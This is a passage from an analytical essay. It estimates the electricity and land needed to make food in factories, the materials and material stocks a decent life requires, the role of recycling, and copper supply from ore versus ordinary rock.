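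A simpler method is to feed microbes sugar from crops. Quorn, a meat substitute already on sale, comes from a fungus grown on glucose from wheat. Leger and colleagues estimate that a hectare used mostly for sugar beet, with a small area of solar panels, could supply protein for 90 people this way. That works out at 3.7 m² and about 19 kWh per kilogram of protein. Microbes can also make egg and milk proteins if engineers give them the right genes.

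### Fat and meat without farms

Fat may be the easiest food to make without organisms. *Food without agriculture* (Davis, Alexander and colleagues, 2023) proposes making it chemically from natural gas, coal or captured carbon dioxide. Fat molecules are simple, and chemists have already learned much of what they need to know by making soap and plastics. According to a 2023 brief from UC Irvine, where Davis works, synthetic fat would cost about 20% more than soybean or palm oil. Making it with captured carbon and clean electricity would emit almost no greenhouse gases.

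A kilogram of fat contains about 10.5 kWh of energy. If a quarter of the electricity used to make it ended up in the fat, each kilogram would take 42 kWh of electricity. The one-quarter figure is a rough but plausible assumption. Leger and colleagues estimate that turning electricity into methanol, a much simpler molecule, is 55% efficient before counting the energy needed to capture the carbon.

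Cultivated meat consists of animal cells grown in a tank, which still need feed in the form of sugar and amino acids. Suppose, for illustration, that the cells turned a third of the protein they received into meat. If bacteria supplied that protein, the feed alone would take about 170 kWh per kilogram of protein in the meat, three times as much as a kilogram of bacterial protein eaten directly.

That still compares well with feeding the bacteria to cattle. Whole bacteria take less electricity to make than purified protein, but cattle turn only about 2% of their feed energy into beef. Even if cattle could live entirely on bacteria, producing 100 kcal of beef a day would take about 1.6 kW of electricity.

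### Plants grown in the dark

Plants can also absorb acetate, a compound closely related to vinegar. Electrolysis can make it from carbon dioxide and water. Crandall, Harland-Dunaway and colleagues (2024), in *Electro-agriculture*, propose growing whole crops on acetate without light. Adult plants mostly burn acetate instead of building tissue from it. Germinating seeds have a metabolic pathway that avoids this loss, and the researchers hope to genetically engineer adult plants to switch it back on. Mushrooms, algae and yeast already grow on acetate, and early trials with lettuce, rice and tomatoes have had some success. Nobody has yet shown that a staple crop can produce a full harvest this way.

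Crandall and colleagues claim that the method turns 4% of sunlight into food, about four times what they assume for photosynthesis. They multiply 22% for solar panels, 39% for making acetate and 42% for turning it into algae. The first two numbers are generous. A whole solar farm captures about 5% of the sunlight that falls on it. They also report that making a gram of acetate takes 61 kJ of electricity. A gram contains only 14.6 kJ, which implies an efficiency of 24%. Capturing carbon dioxide from the air adds 17.5% to the electricity needed.

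In one calculation, Crandall and colleagues get 9.3 kg of plant matter a year from each square metre of solar panels, nearly six times the 1.6 kg they cite for maize and a wheat-rye hybrid. If we use the roughly 100 kWh a year that a square metre of solar farm actually delivers, the same calculation gives 1.4 kg. The method could still produce more than an average wheat field, which yields far less than 1.6 kg, but not more than a very good one.

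Their main claim, that the United States could cut its agricultural land by 88%, also depends mostly on a change in diet. They apply Poore and Nemecek's 76% saving from giving up animal products. Growing the remaining crops on acetate would then halve the land still needed.

With these corrections, a kilogram of dry algae takes about 71 kWh to produce. If crops used acetate as efficiently as algae and half of each plant were edible, a kilogram of dry food would take 141 kWh.

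### Wheat under lamps

Indoor farms stack crops in layers and light them with LEDs. *Wheat yield potential in controlled-environment vertical farms* (Asseng, Guarin and colleagues, 2020) estimates that a ten-layer building could produce 700 to 1,940 tonnes of wheat per hectare a year, compared with a world average of 3.2 tonnes in fields.

That comparison counts the land under the building but not the land that supplies its electricity. The higher estimate assumes very bright light, day and night, with each square metre of crop receiving 2,000 micromoles of light particles a second, as Outlook India's *Wheat may be grown indoors* reports. This is about 435 watts of light, and LEDs that are 50% efficient would need 870 watts to produce it. Ten layers covering a hectare would then use

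870 watts × 10 × 10,000 = 87 megawatts.

Over a year this comes to about 760 million kWh, or 390 kWh per kilogram of wheat. Generating that electricity would take around 760 hectares of solar farm. When that land is counted, the yield is only 2.5 tonnes per hectare, less than the average field produces.

Experiments support this electricity estimate. In *Positive impact of hydroponics and artificial light on yield and quality* (2025), Bassu, Eichelsbacher and colleagues grew wheat indoors under three levels of light. Their best crop yielded 13.6 tonnes of dry grain per hectare in 76 days, compared with 3.8 tonnes for the same variety in a field. Growing that crop all year in ten layers would produce about 760 tonnes per hectare a year at normal moisture, close to Asseng's lower estimate. LEDs of the same efficiency would use about 360 kWh per kilogram of dry grain.

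Lovat and colleagues found a similar result across 19 studies of indoor farms, which turned between 0.4% and 1.9% of their electricity into food energy. Even at 2%, a kilogram of dry food takes 250 kWh of electricity, which costs about $10, while farmers sell a kilogram of wheat for less than $1. The researchers think efficiency could approach 10%, because lamps can be made to emit only the wavelengths that plants use and extra carbon dioxide helps plants waste less energy. At 10% efficiency and one cent per kWh, the electricity for a kilogram would cost about 50 cents.

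Vegetables such as lettuce are about 95% water, so a fresh kilogram needs only around 12.5 kWh. Greenhouses are often a better choice because they use sunlight. According to *Opportunities to produce food from substantially less land*, greenhouse tomatoes can yield over 500 tonnes per hectare, at least 15 times as much as outdoor tomatoes.

### A year's food for one person

The table gives a diet of 2,200 kcal a day from the most efficient source for each type of food. Its figures are based on a solar farm producing 100 kWh per square metre a year, and exclude the factories, which are small compared with the solar farms.

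| Food | Amount a day | Electricity per kg | Power | Solar farm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protein from bacteria | 80 g (320 kcal) | 57 kWh | 190 W | 17 m² |
| Synthetic fat | 80 g (720 kcal) | 42 kWh | 140 W | 12 m² |
| Starch from plants grown on acetate | 275 g (1,100 kcal) | 141 kWh | 1,620 W | 142 m² |
| Indoor vegetables | 300 g (60 kcal) | 12.5 kWh | 160 W | 14 m² |
| **Total** | **2,200 kcal** | | **2,100 W** | **185 m²** |

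The starch figure is the most speculative because it depends on crops that don't exist yet. Getting the starch from wheat grown under lamps instead would raise the total to about 4.6 kW.

For ten billion people, the diet in the table would take 21 TW and 1.85 million km² of solar farms, about 1.4% of the Earth's ice-free land. How large this demand looks depends on what else people use:

| Reference level | Without this food | With it | Increase |
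| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decent | 7 TW | 28 TW | 300% |
| World average | 25 TW | 46 TW | 84% |
| United States | 90 TW | 111 TW | 23% |
| Generous | 1,000 TW | 1,021 TW | 2% |

In the model behind the lowest estimate of the energy needed for a decent life, supplying food takes about 73 watts a person, because crops in fields grow in sunlight rather than electric light. Moving all food production indoors would raise that nearly thirtyfold, to about 2 kW. For someone who uses 100 kW, the increase would be only about 2% of the total.

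The diet's electricity use could fall to about 0.6 kW if several hoped-for improvements all worked. Making bacterial protein would have to take only 18 kWh per kilogram, and indoor farms would have to reach 10% efficiency. Acetate production would have to reach 45% and plant growth 50%, as Crandall and colleagues project, and three-quarters of each plant would have to be edible.

### The industry in 2025 and 2026

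Production is still tiny. The Finnish company Solar Foods opened its first commercial-scale factory in April 2024 to make Solein, a protein-rich powder from bacteria that live on hydrogen. The factory has reached its planned capacity of 160 tonnes a year and was due to expand to 230 tonnes in 2026 (Westerholm, *The ramp-up of production at Solar Foods' 01 production facility progresses*). If the powder is 65% protein, 230 tonnes a year would meet the protein needs of about 5,000 people.

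Green Queen's *Ahead of EU Approval, Solar Foods Gets $90M Funding Package* reports that Solar Foods' planned second factory would make 12,800 tonnes a year from 2028, at €4.30 to €5.20 per kilogram of protein. Supplying ten billion people would take about 35,000 factories of that size. In mid-2026 Solar Foods had secured public funding, but The Plant Base reported that the company had not made a final decision to build and was still seeking binding customer orders.

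The projected price is close to the $4 to $5 that Leger and colleagues estimated. By their figures, pea protein costs about the same ($5), whey costs more ($7) and soybean meal costs far less ($1). Bacterial protein could therefore compete in some human foods well before it replaced soy in animal feed.

Approval of new foods can take years. Singapore approved Solein in 2022, and its maker has begun selling it in the United States but was still waiting for EU approval in mid-2026. AgFunderNews' *The Protein Brewery wins EU approval for Fermotein mycoprotein* describes a fungal protein that won EU approval in 2026, six years after the company applied.

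Cultivated meat has also met political opposition. Italy banned its sale in 2023, and Florida and Alabama did so in 2024. Indoor farming has struggled mainly with costs. Among the best-funded American companies in the field, Bowery Farming closed in 2024 and Plenty filed for bankruptcy in 2025.

### Large tanks, missing nutrients and reluctant eaters

Solar Foods' first factory grows about one gram of bacteria per litre of tank an hour. At that rate, protein for ten billion people would require about 50 million cubic metres of tanks, or 20,000 Olympic swimming pools. Robots could presumably build the tanks, but keeping them running would be harder. Hydrogen barely dissolves in water, so the factory has to stir the tanks vigorously and remove the heat this creates. Methanol dissolves easily but can slow the bacteria's growth.

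Unwanted microbes can also ruin a batch. Cultivated meat is especially vulnerable because animal cells typically take about a day to divide, while many bacteria can divide in less than an hour. In a tank of sugar and amino acids, the descendants of a single stray bacterium can soon outnumber the animal cells. Bacteria that live on hydrogen grow faster than animal cells and need no sugar, which should make contamination easier to control.

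Bacterial protein contains all the essential amino acids, and whole bacteria are rich in B vitamins, iron and zinc. But people can't eat them in large amounts, because the bacteria's DNA and RNA break down into uric acid, which can cause gout. Filtering solves this problem but may also remove some of the vitamins and minerals. Synthetic fats would need to include the few fatty acids the body can't make. Supplements could probably fill most of these gaps, though no large population has lived on such a diet for decades to show that nothing is missing. Factories would still need phosphorus, as farms do, but could waste less of it.

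Indoor wheat raises fewer nutritional concerns. In experiments by Bassu and colleagues, it had more protein than field wheat, up to 25%. Its zinc content fell as yields rose but stayed within the normal range. A type of gluten protein linked to wheat allergy made up 12% of the gluten, compared with 8% in the same variety grown in a field.

There is less evidence on whether people would eat these foods. Solar Foods says its customers like Solein's taste, but a company's report of its own customers is weak evidence. Leger and colleagues point out that people have long eaten foods made with microbes, such as bread and soy sauce, and that Quorn has found buyers. They still think that, except on price, bacterial protein suits animal feed better than human food. People may accept it more readily as an ingredient than as a replacement for steak. Singapore EDB's *Singapore first to approve protein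 made from air* mentions plans to add Solein to bread and pasta.

### How far electricity can replace land

The next table compares the electricity each replacement needs with the farmland it frees. The daily amounts are the same as in the diets above, and the land figures, except the one for soy, are Poore and Nemecek's averages.

| Food from farms | Replacement | Electricity | Farmland freed | Watts per m² freed |
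| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beef, 25 g | Bacterial protein | 12 W | 2,990 m² | 0.004 |
| Rapeseed oil, 80 g | Synthetic fat | 140 W | 350 m² | 0.4 |
| Soy protein, 80 g | Bacterial protein | 190 W | 250 m² | 0.8 |
| Vegetables, 300 g | Indoor vegetables | 160 W | 66 m² | 2.4 |
| Bread, 1,100 kcal | Plants grown on acetate | 1,620 W | 560 m² | 2.9 |
| Bread, 1,100 kcal | Indoor wheat | 4,200 W | 560 m² | 7.5 |

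A solar farm produces about 11 watts per square metre, so a replacement saves land overall if it uses less power than that for each square metre of farmland it frees. All six replacements do, but the saving for bread is uncertain. If the wheat came from fields with the yield that Leger and colleagues report, and no food were lost on the way to the shop, the bread would need only about 290 m² of farmland. Growing the wheat under lamps would then take more land than it freed.

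Replacing beef with bacterial protein would free by far the most land per unit of electricity. It would take twelve watts per person, about what an LED bulb uses, and free nearly 3,000 m² per person, or 30 million km² for ten billion people. Beans would free almost as much land with hardly any electricity, so bacterial protein's advantage depends on whether it can imitate meat well enough for people to switch.

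A mixed system, in which factories make the protein and fat and farms grow the starch and vegetables, would avoid most of the electricity demand. Each person would need about 330 watts and 655 m² of land, including the area for solar panels. That is roughly half the land needed for the diet without animal products and an eighth of the 5,000 m² needed for the example diet with beef and milk. For ten billion people, the total would be 3.3 TW and 6.6 million km². Moving the starch and vegetables indoors too would free another 4.7 million km² but require an extra 18 TW.

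Whether making food this way is worthwhile depends on what else could use the land and electricity. The solar farms could stand in deserts, where they would displace little wildlife and no crops. Even if they took up as much land as the crops they replaced, they could therefore free fertile ground for forests. An economy short of electricity but not of land would do better to keep growing wheat in fields.

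## The materials a good life uses and holds

A decent life takes about 5 tonnes of raw materials a year, compared with a world average of 13 tonnes and about 30 tonnes in the United States. It also depends on about 40 tonnes of buildings, roads and machines, while a resident of a rich country has about 180 tonnes. Maintaining these takes little newly mined material if people recycle most of what wears out. A growing economy can't rely on recycling to the same extent, because the scrap from old machines is only enough to replace them.

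### What the world extracts

In its 2024 assessment, the International Resource Panel reports that material extraction has risen from 30 billion tonnes in 1970 to 106 billion. If present trends continue, it expects about 160 billion tonnes by 2060, or 16 tonnes per person in a population of ten billion. The breakdown below is for 2019, when the total was 100.6 billion tonnes, and comes from a news report quoted in Energy Skeptic's *Limits to Growth*.

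| Group | Examples | Billion tonnes | Tonnes per person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minerals | Sand, gravel, limestone, clay | 50.8 | 6.6 |
| Biomass | Crops, wood | 24.6 | 3.2 |
| Fossil fuels | Coal, oil, gas | 15.1 | 2.0 |
| Metal ores | Iron ore, copper ore | 10.1 | 1.3 |

Biomass was the largest group in 1970, according to Statista, but minerals have since overtaken it.

An economy that ran on electricity would use nearly 2 tonnes less fossil fuel per person, since it would need hardly any except to make plastics and other chemicals. It would need more metal, though. Solar and wind plants take 6 to 40 times as much copper as fossil-fuelled ones, as Vélez-Henao and Pauliuk (2023) note in *Material Requirements of Decent Living Standards*. Demand for minerals depends mainly on how much people build, and demand for biomass on what they eat, so electrification would affect both less.

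Clean electricity probably saves material overall, because coal can be burned only once, while a solar panel works for decades. *Water, land, materials, and emissions for providing decent living standards* (Vélez-Henao, Streeck and colleagues, 2026) estimates that electricity accounts for 34% of the materials needed to give everyone a decent life with 2015 technology. Low-carbon electricity would cut the total by 29%, eliminating about 85% of the material used for electricity.

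The saving might be smaller for an economy that relied on solar power. In the 2023 study, electricity accounted for only 17% of materials. Using Norway's grid, which is nearly all hydropower, reduced the total by 14%. Using Germany's grid raised it by 1%, even though Germany used more solar and wind power and less fossil fuel than the world average. The researchers attributed this to Germany's lack of hydropower.

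### The materials of a decent life

Vélez-Henao and Pauliuk started from much the same list of goods as the energy studies. Like those studies, they spread what goes into durable goods over the goods' lifetimes, 80 years for buildings. They then used a database of industrial processes to trace each item back to the ore, fuel, stone and crops used to produce it. They also estimated each person's share of the factories, roads and pipelines that supply these goods.

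The table adds up their figures for each need. "Held directly" means the buildings, vehicles and appliances that people use, and "held indirectly" means the industry and infrastructure behind them.

| Need | Amount per person | Materials (kg a year) | Held directly (kg) | Held indirectly (kg) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Food | 2,100 kcal a day | 2,360 | 30 | 4,540 |
| Travel | 8,300 km a year | 1,560 | 640 | 3,370 |
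| Housing | 15 m² | 530 | 20,910 | 230 |
| Shops, offices and other shared buildings | 4.7 m² | 450 | 5,510 | 340 |
| Communication | A phone and a share of a laptop | 290 | 1 | 340 |
| Schools | 2.5 m² | 290 | 2,690 | 350 |
| Health care | 1.6 m² | 260 | 1,820 | 210 |
| Clothing | 2.4 kg a year, plus washing | 160 | 40 | 320 |
| Hygiene | 50 litres of water a day | 110 | 0 | 1,110 |
| **Total (rounded)** | | **6,000** | **32,000** | **11,000** |

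(The paper's table gives 56 kg for milk. This must be a misprint for about 560 kg, which is what its other figures for milk imply and what its total requires.)

Buildings make up 98% of the materials people hold directly, but only about 11% of the materials used each year, because they last a long time. For example, one person's housing contains 18.5 tonnes of concrete, which averages 230 kg a year over its lifetime. Food makes up a larger share of yearly use than of holdings, because people eat it and have to replace it. The largest single item in yearly use is driving about 2,800 km, which takes 1.1 tonnes of material.

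The total ranges from 3 to 14 tonnes depending on how people meet the same needs. At the low end they eat a potato-based vegan diet, live in wooden apartment buildings and drive about a quarter less. At the high end they live in concrete towers, eat meat and rice, and drive electric cars, which take more metal than petrol cars. The list leaves out hospital beds, medical instruments, school desks and data centres, so the central estimate of 6 tonnes is probably somewhat low for the life it describes.

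The 6 tonnes include rock that miners move to reach the ore and crop residues left in the field. Official footprints leave these out, and without them the total falls to 4.6 tonnes. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues use this lower figure as their minimum and raise it to 8.4 tonnes to allow for present inequality within countries. The average person used 12 tonnes in 2019.

Material needs vary more between countries than energy needs do. Vélez-Henao and colleagues found that a decent life with 2015 technology would take 3 tonnes of materials a person in Ethiopia, which runs on hydropower, and 16 tonnes in South Africa, which burns a lot of coal. They put the world total at 35 billion tonnes, or 4.8 tonnes a person. Clean electricity, half as much meat and less driving would cut this to 24 billion tonnes, or 3.3 tonnes a person.

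### Would 30% of today's resources be enough?

Hickel and Sullivan (2024), in *How much growth is required to achieve good lives for all*, draw a striking conclusion from these studies. They argue that 8.5 billion people could live decently on about 30% of the energy and materials the world uses now. Their calculation multiplies the needs of one person by the population and compares the result with use in 2019:

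| | Per person | 8.5 billion people | Share of 2019 use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Energy, most efficient technology | 14.7 GJ | 125 EJ | 30% |
| Energy, good current technology | 21.5 GJ | 183 EJ | 44% |
| Materials, ambitious changes | 3.27 tonnes | 28 billion tonnes | 29% |
| Materials, modest changes | 4.74 tonnes | 40 billion tonnes | 42% |

The headline figure therefore relies on the more ambitious version of each estimate. For materials, that version assumes renewable energy, vegetarian diets, apartment buildings that use more wood, and moving 54% of car travel to public transport. Hickel and Sullivan also give a version that allows for the inequality people consider fair, which adds 40% and brings materials to 39 billion tonnes. If inequality stayed as it is, the later study's 8.4 tonnes per person would total 71 billion tonnes, or 75% of 2019 use.

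McElroy and O'Neill objected that the energy estimates include too few goods, and the same objection applies to materials. In the published version of their study, the life that British focus groups considered the minimum acceptable takes 13.2 tonnes of materials per person a year with existing supply chains. For 8.5 billion people, that is 112 billion tonnes a year, more than the world used in 2019.

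(The published version also puts the energy needed for that life at 73 GJ a person, less than half the 165 GJ in the draft. The draft's other energy figures were probably too high as well.)

Part of the gap between 3.27 and 13.2 tonnes comes from technology, as it does for energy. But McElroy and O'Neill's draft used the same supply chains for both lives, and the fuller life still took 11.5 tonnes of material, twice the 5.7 tonnes for the bare list. Hickel and Sullivan call their standard a floor and say that everyone could have three times as much within present resource use. Doubling it, in line with the draft's ratio, would fit within that allowance, but only with the technology and diets Hickel and Sullivan assume.

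A total in tonnes is also of doubtful use. In *Decoupling or Degrowth*, a reply to an earlier article by Hickel, the Breakthrough Institute argues that reducing everything to a material footprint doesn't help solve problems of scarcity or environmental damage. The same objection applies to Hickel and Sullivan's use of energy and materials as a proxy for productive capacity. Half of the tonnes are sand, gravel and similar minerals, and a gravel pit can't be converted to make medicine. Robots might make it easier to switch production between goods, but the 30% figure doesn't show how easy that would be.

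Others object to the politics. According to an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, a wider programme to end poverty through redistribution instead of growth, endorsed by Hickel and more than 350 others, would hurt the poor. This objection is about how to get goods to people, so it doesn't affect the physical estimate.

The claim holds up as a statement about a spartan life with very good technology. *Future Energy and Material Scenarios Based on Decent Living Standards* (2026), a review of 96 studies, similarly finds that meeting everyone's basic needs would take much less energy than people already use for consumption above that level. For a fuller life, the answer depends heavily on how far technology improves:

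| Standard | Tonnes per person | Ten billion people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decent life, ambitious changes | 3.3 | 33 billion tonnes |
| Decent life, central estimate | 4.6 | 46 billion tonnes |
| Decent life for the poorest, present inequality | 8.4 | 84 billion tonnes |
| World average in 2019 | 12 | 120 billion tonnes |
| British minimum, present supply chains | 13.2 | 132 billion tonnes |
| United States average | 30 | 300 billion tonnes |

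### How much people have in use

Streeck, Vélez-Henao and colleagues (2025), in *Small increases in material stocks to achieve decent living standards globally*, estimate that the world had 710 billion tonnes of material in use in 2015, or 97 tonnes a person. That total excludes the gravel under roads and other civil engineering works. Rich regions averaged 181 tonnes a person. A decent life takes an average of 38 tonnes a person, ranging from 29 to 50 by region.

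Only 27% of the existing stock helped provide decent lives. The rest included larger homes, offices and infrastructure beyond what the standard requires. Bringing everyone up to the standard would take another 82 billion tonnes, an increase of 12%. But if poorer countries built the way rich ones have, the total would double to about 1,400 billion tonnes. Switching to renewable energy would also raise the stock needed for a decent life by 1% to 45%.

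Most of this weight is concrete and other minerals. The items in the 2023 study add up to 26 tonnes of concrete and 1.5 tonnes of steel for one person's share of decent buildings. The 82 billion tonnes of additions are 87% minerals and 10% metals. If the 181 tonnes for a resident of a rich country have the same mix, they would include roughly 157 tonnes of minerals and 18 tonnes of metal. Commonly quoted figures for rich countries are in the same range, with about 10 to 15 tonnes of steel and 150 to 300 kg of copper per person.

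These stocks are still growing in most rich regions, but growth is slowing. In the decade to 2016, rich regions added between 0.7 and 4.2 tonnes a person each year. Even at 4.2 tonnes a year, a stock of 181 tonnes would take 43 years to double. The region that includes China was adding 12.9 tonnes a person a year at its peak. Vélez-Henao and Pauliuk describe the stocks of Germany and Japan as close to saturated. This evidence suggests that stocks in rich countries are levelling off, but it doesn't show that most have stopped growing.

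Cheap automated construction could restart the growth. The affluent energy budget allowed 250 m² of floor space per person. If built with the same 1.4 tonnes of material per square metre as the decent home, that space would take about 350 tonnes, nearly twice the material now in use for all purposes per resident of a rich country. More wood and lighter construction would reduce this.

### Maintaining a stock with recycled material

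Recycling can supply part of the yearly flow that maintains a steady stock. If people recycle a fraction *r* of the material in worn-out things, then

newly mined material = (stock ÷ lifetime) × (1 − *r*).

Take someone with 12 tonnes of steel, of which 9.6 tonnes are in buildings that last 80 years and 2.4 tonnes are in vehicles and machines that last 15. (The split is invented, but the lifetimes are those in the 2023 study for buildings and cars.)

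| Use | Stock | Lifetime | Replaced each year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buildings | 9,600 kg | 80 years | 120 kg |
| Vehicles and machines | 2,400 kg | 15 years | 160 kg |
| **Total** | **12,000 kg** | | **280 kg** |

Vehicles and machines contain a fifth of the steel but account for more than half of the replacement, so making them last longer would save more than a similar improvement in buildings. If 85% of old steel is recycled into new steel, mines have to supply 280 × 0.15 = 42 kg a year. At 95%, they have to supply 14 kg, which is two-thirds less. Reaching 95% may be hard, since some steel rusts away, stays buried in foundations or gets mixed with other metals.

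By the same numbers, a tonne of steel spends an average of 12,000 ÷ 280 = 43 years in each product. With 85% recycling, it goes through an average of 1 ÷ 0.15 = 6.7 products, so it stays in use for nearly 290 years.

Maintaining 12 tonnes of steel per person for ten billion people would take 2.8 billion tonnes of steel a year, including 0.42 billion tonnes made from mined ore. Building that stock from nothing would take 120 billion tonnes, equal to nearly three centuries of production from mined ore at that rate.

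Growth changes the result, because the material for a larger stock has to come from somewhere:

newly mined material = growth of the stock + (1 − *r*) × material in worn-out things.

A stock that doubles every 20 years grows by about 3.5% a year. For 12 tonnes of steel, that is 420 kg in a year, ten times the 42 kg that maintenance requires. Even perfect recycling would supply none of this growth. So if people's stocks level off while an AI economy keeps expanding, nearly all new mining will supply the AI economy.

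### Whether rich economies are dematerializing

Dematerialization can mean that an economy uses less material per dollar, or that it uses less material in total. If income grows by 2% a year and material use per dollar falls by 1.5% a year, total use still rises by about 0.5% a year. Nearly everyone agrees that material use per dollar often falls, but they disagree about total use.

The writer Chris Goodall argued in 2011 that Britain had reached "peak stuff" in the early 2000s, before the financial crisis. The environmental scientist Jesse Ausubel later found that American use of many commodities had stopped growing or begun to fall, even as the economy and population grew. If they are right, people in rich countries may be close to having as much material as they want.

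The main objection to these findings is that they leave out much of the material behind imported goods, a problem that also arises with energy. In 2015 Wiedmann and colleagues calculated material footprints for 186 countries and found that much of rich countries' apparent progress disappeared once those materials were counted. Hickel and Sullivan cite an estimate that, on net, 43% of the materials rich countries use come from the rest of the world. Footprints are less certain than domestic figures because they depend on models of trade, but they are the better measure of what people's lives require.

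Haberl and colleagues (2020) reviewed more than 800 studies of economic growth, resource use and emissions. They found that resource use often grows more slowly than GDP, but that lasting falls in total use are rare. McElroy and O'Neill cite the review as showing that the necessary cuts in resource use are incompatible with endless GDP growth. That claim goes beyond the historical evidence, because none of the economies studied ran mainly on solar power or had finished building solar infrastructure. But the review is strong evidence that growth alone doesn't reduce material use.

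Among countries that use more material than a decent life requires, about four in five had growing material footprints between 1990 and 2019, according to Millward-Hopkins and colleagues. But the world average has stayed at around 12 to 13 tonnes a person since 2011, according to the Systems Change Lab, although incomes rose. Total extraction kept growing because the population did. The average may have levelled off partly because construction slowed in China, in which case building booms elsewhere could push it up again.

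Material use per person therefore seems more likely to level off than to fall far on its own. Replacing fossil fuels could cut the average of 13 tonnes by nearly 2, minus whatever extra metal and concrete the new power plants need. To get from there to 5 tonnes, people would have to eat, build and travel differently, and they would have little reason to do so in an economy with abundant energy and robots.

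## Whether scarce elements set a limit

Ten billion people could live well without running out of any element if they had plenty of energy. They could replace most scarce metals, recycle the rest, and if necessary extract copper and phosphorus from ordinary rock. But extracting copper from ordinary rock would take about a hundred times as much energy as extracting it from the poorest ores. An AI economy that covered the land with solar panels could use up all the copper ore that geologists expect to exist.

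### Reserves, resources and the crust

A reserve is the ore that miners could extract profitably at the time of the estimate. Resources also include deposits that might become profitable later and undiscovered ones that geologists expect to exist. The crust contains far more than either, spread thinly through common rock.

The first four rows of the table are based on *Copper* (Flanagan, 2026), a report for the US Geological Survey (USGS). The last row is a rough estimate that assumes copper makes up 50 parts per million of a continental crust weighing 2 × 10^19 tonnes.

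| Copper | Billion tonnes | Years at the 2025 rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mined in 2025 | 0.023 | 1 |
| Reserves | 0.98 | 43 |
| Identified resources (including reserves) | 1.5 | 65 |
| Identified and undiscovered resources | 5 | 220 |
| Continental crust | 1,000,000 | 43 million |

Copper reserves would last about 43 years at today's rate of mining, but the world won't run out then, because reserves change. In 1970 they were 280 million tonnes. Miners have since extracted about 712 million tonnes, yet reserves are now 980 million, according to USGS's *Mineral Commodity Summaries* (2026). The agency compares reserves to a working inventory. Drilling is expensive, so companies have little reason to confirm deposits they won't mine for decades. Estimates of total resources have also grown, from 1.6 billion tonnes in 1970 to 5 billion.

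Dividing reserves by yearly use can also mislead in the opposite direction, because use can grow. If it grows at a steady rate *g*, a supply lasts

years = ln(1 + *g* × supply ÷ present yearly use) ÷ *g*.

If an AI economy's use of copper doubled every year (*g* = 0.69), reserves would last 4.9 years and the full 5 billion tonnes would last 7.2. Finding five times as much ore would therefore add a little over two years.

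### The argument for substitution

Goeller and Weinberg (1978), in *The Age of Substitutability*, argue that a society with enough energy can live on nearly inexhaustible materials with little loss of comfort. They make exceptions for phosphorus, a few trace elements that farming needs, and fossil fuels. They expected such a society to rely mainly on iron, aluminium, magnesium, glass, cement, wood and plastics. They presented the argument in a 1975 lecture on what to do when the mercury runs out, and published it in *Science* in 1976.

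The composition of the crust supports them. By weight, it is 27% silicon, 8% aluminium, 5.8% iron and 2.8% magnesium, according to the geologist Brian Skinner (1979) in *Earth resources*. Many substitutes for copper are already in use. Flanagan lists aluminium for power cables, optical fibre for telecommunications and plastic for water pipes.

But substitutes are often worse. Scientific American's *Elemental Urgency* reports a 2015 study by Graedel and colleagues, which found that most metals have inadequate substitutes or none. This is a serious problem for a manufacturer who needs the same performance next year. It matters less for Goeller and Weinberg's argument, because they allow decades for redesign and accept some loss of performance.

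The economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, in *Comments on the Papers by Daly and Stiglitz*, attacked a different kind of substitution, in which machines replace natural resources. Some economists had modelled output as

output = capital^a × resources^b × labour^c.

If *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.1 (illustrative values), an economy can halve its resource use and keep its output the same by increasing its capital by 41%. It can repeat this forever, so any quantity of resources, however small, is enough. Georgescu-Roegen replied that capital is itself made of resources, and that no machine or worker can create the material it works on. He thought that scarcity of matter might prove more critical than scarcity of energy.

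He was right about the equation, and his objection would apply to robots too. But it doesn't rule out replacing scarce materials with common ones, as Goeller and Weinberg proposed. Using a metal also doesn't destroy its atoms. They end up in scrap, landfill or the sea, and recovering them mainly takes energy. In *On the Practical Limits of Substitution*, Ayres rejects both extremes and argues that the range of real disagreement is much narrower. For copper, we can estimate that range in gigajoules.

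### A person's copper from ore and from rock

Skinner argued that miners will face a sudden jump in costs, which he called the mineralogical barrier. Most scarce elements form their own minerals only where they make up at least about 0.1% of the rock. Below that, their atoms sit inside common minerals, in place of atoms of similar size and charge. Much of the copper in ordinary rock, for example, is in biotite, a mica.

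This matters because miners normally throw away most of the rock before any chemical processing. They crush copper ore, separate out the grains of copper mineral, and smelt the resulting concentrate, which may be 30% copper. Ordinary rock has no such grains, so miners could at best separate out the biotite and break all of it down chemically.

Skinner estimated the energy this would take by assuming that biotite is a third of the rock and takes as much energy to break down as clay does when used as a source of aluminium. For one kilogram of copper from rock containing 0.01%:

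- mining and concentrating 10 tonnes of rock takes 3.1 GJ
- breaking down 3.3 tonnes of biotite takes 53.2 GJ
- smelting takes 0.05 GJ

The table converts Skinner's figures to gigajoules and applies them to 200 kg of copper, a typical amount in use per person in a rich country. The last column covers the case in which copper products last 40 years and people recycle 80% of the metal, so each person needs 200 ÷ 40 × 0.2 = 1 kg of new copper a year.

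| Source | Energy per kg | First 200 kg | Replacing losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical ore, 0.7% copper | 0.12 GJ | 25 GJ | 4 W |
| Poorest ore, 0.1% | 0.58 GJ | 117 GJ | 19 W |
| Ordinary rock, 0.01% | 56 GJ | 11,300 GJ | 1,800 W |

Extracting copper from poor ore takes little energy. Extracting it from ordinary rock takes 97 times as much, partly because the rock contains a tenth as much copper and partly because of the barrier. Replacing losses would then take 1.8 kW per person, more than twice the 0.7 kW needed for a decent life but less than 2% of the generous level of 100 kW.

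Building up the first 200 kg per person is harder. Extracting it all from rock for ten billion people would take about 170 years of the world's present energy supply. An economy with a petawatt of power could do it in under four years if it used all of that power for extraction. Replacing losses would also require mining 100 billion tonnes of rock a year, about as much material as the world now extracts for all purposes.

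These figures could be too low or too high. Skinner called the estimate for rock optimistic because it is a long extrapolation and assumes that no copper is lost. Rock with 0.01% copper is also about twice as rich as the average assumed above. But he attributed all the energy to copper, though the same rock would also yield aluminium, iron and other metals. Breaking down the biotite accounts for 94% of the energy, so a way to dissolve the copper out of it could greatly lower the total.

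There may also be intermediate sources. Lumps of manganese and iron oxides on the deep-sea floor contain up to 1.5% copper. Extracting that copper would take only about 0.4 GJ per kilogram, according to Skinner's curve for metal trapped inside other minerals. Skinner doubted that most scarce metals have such sources.

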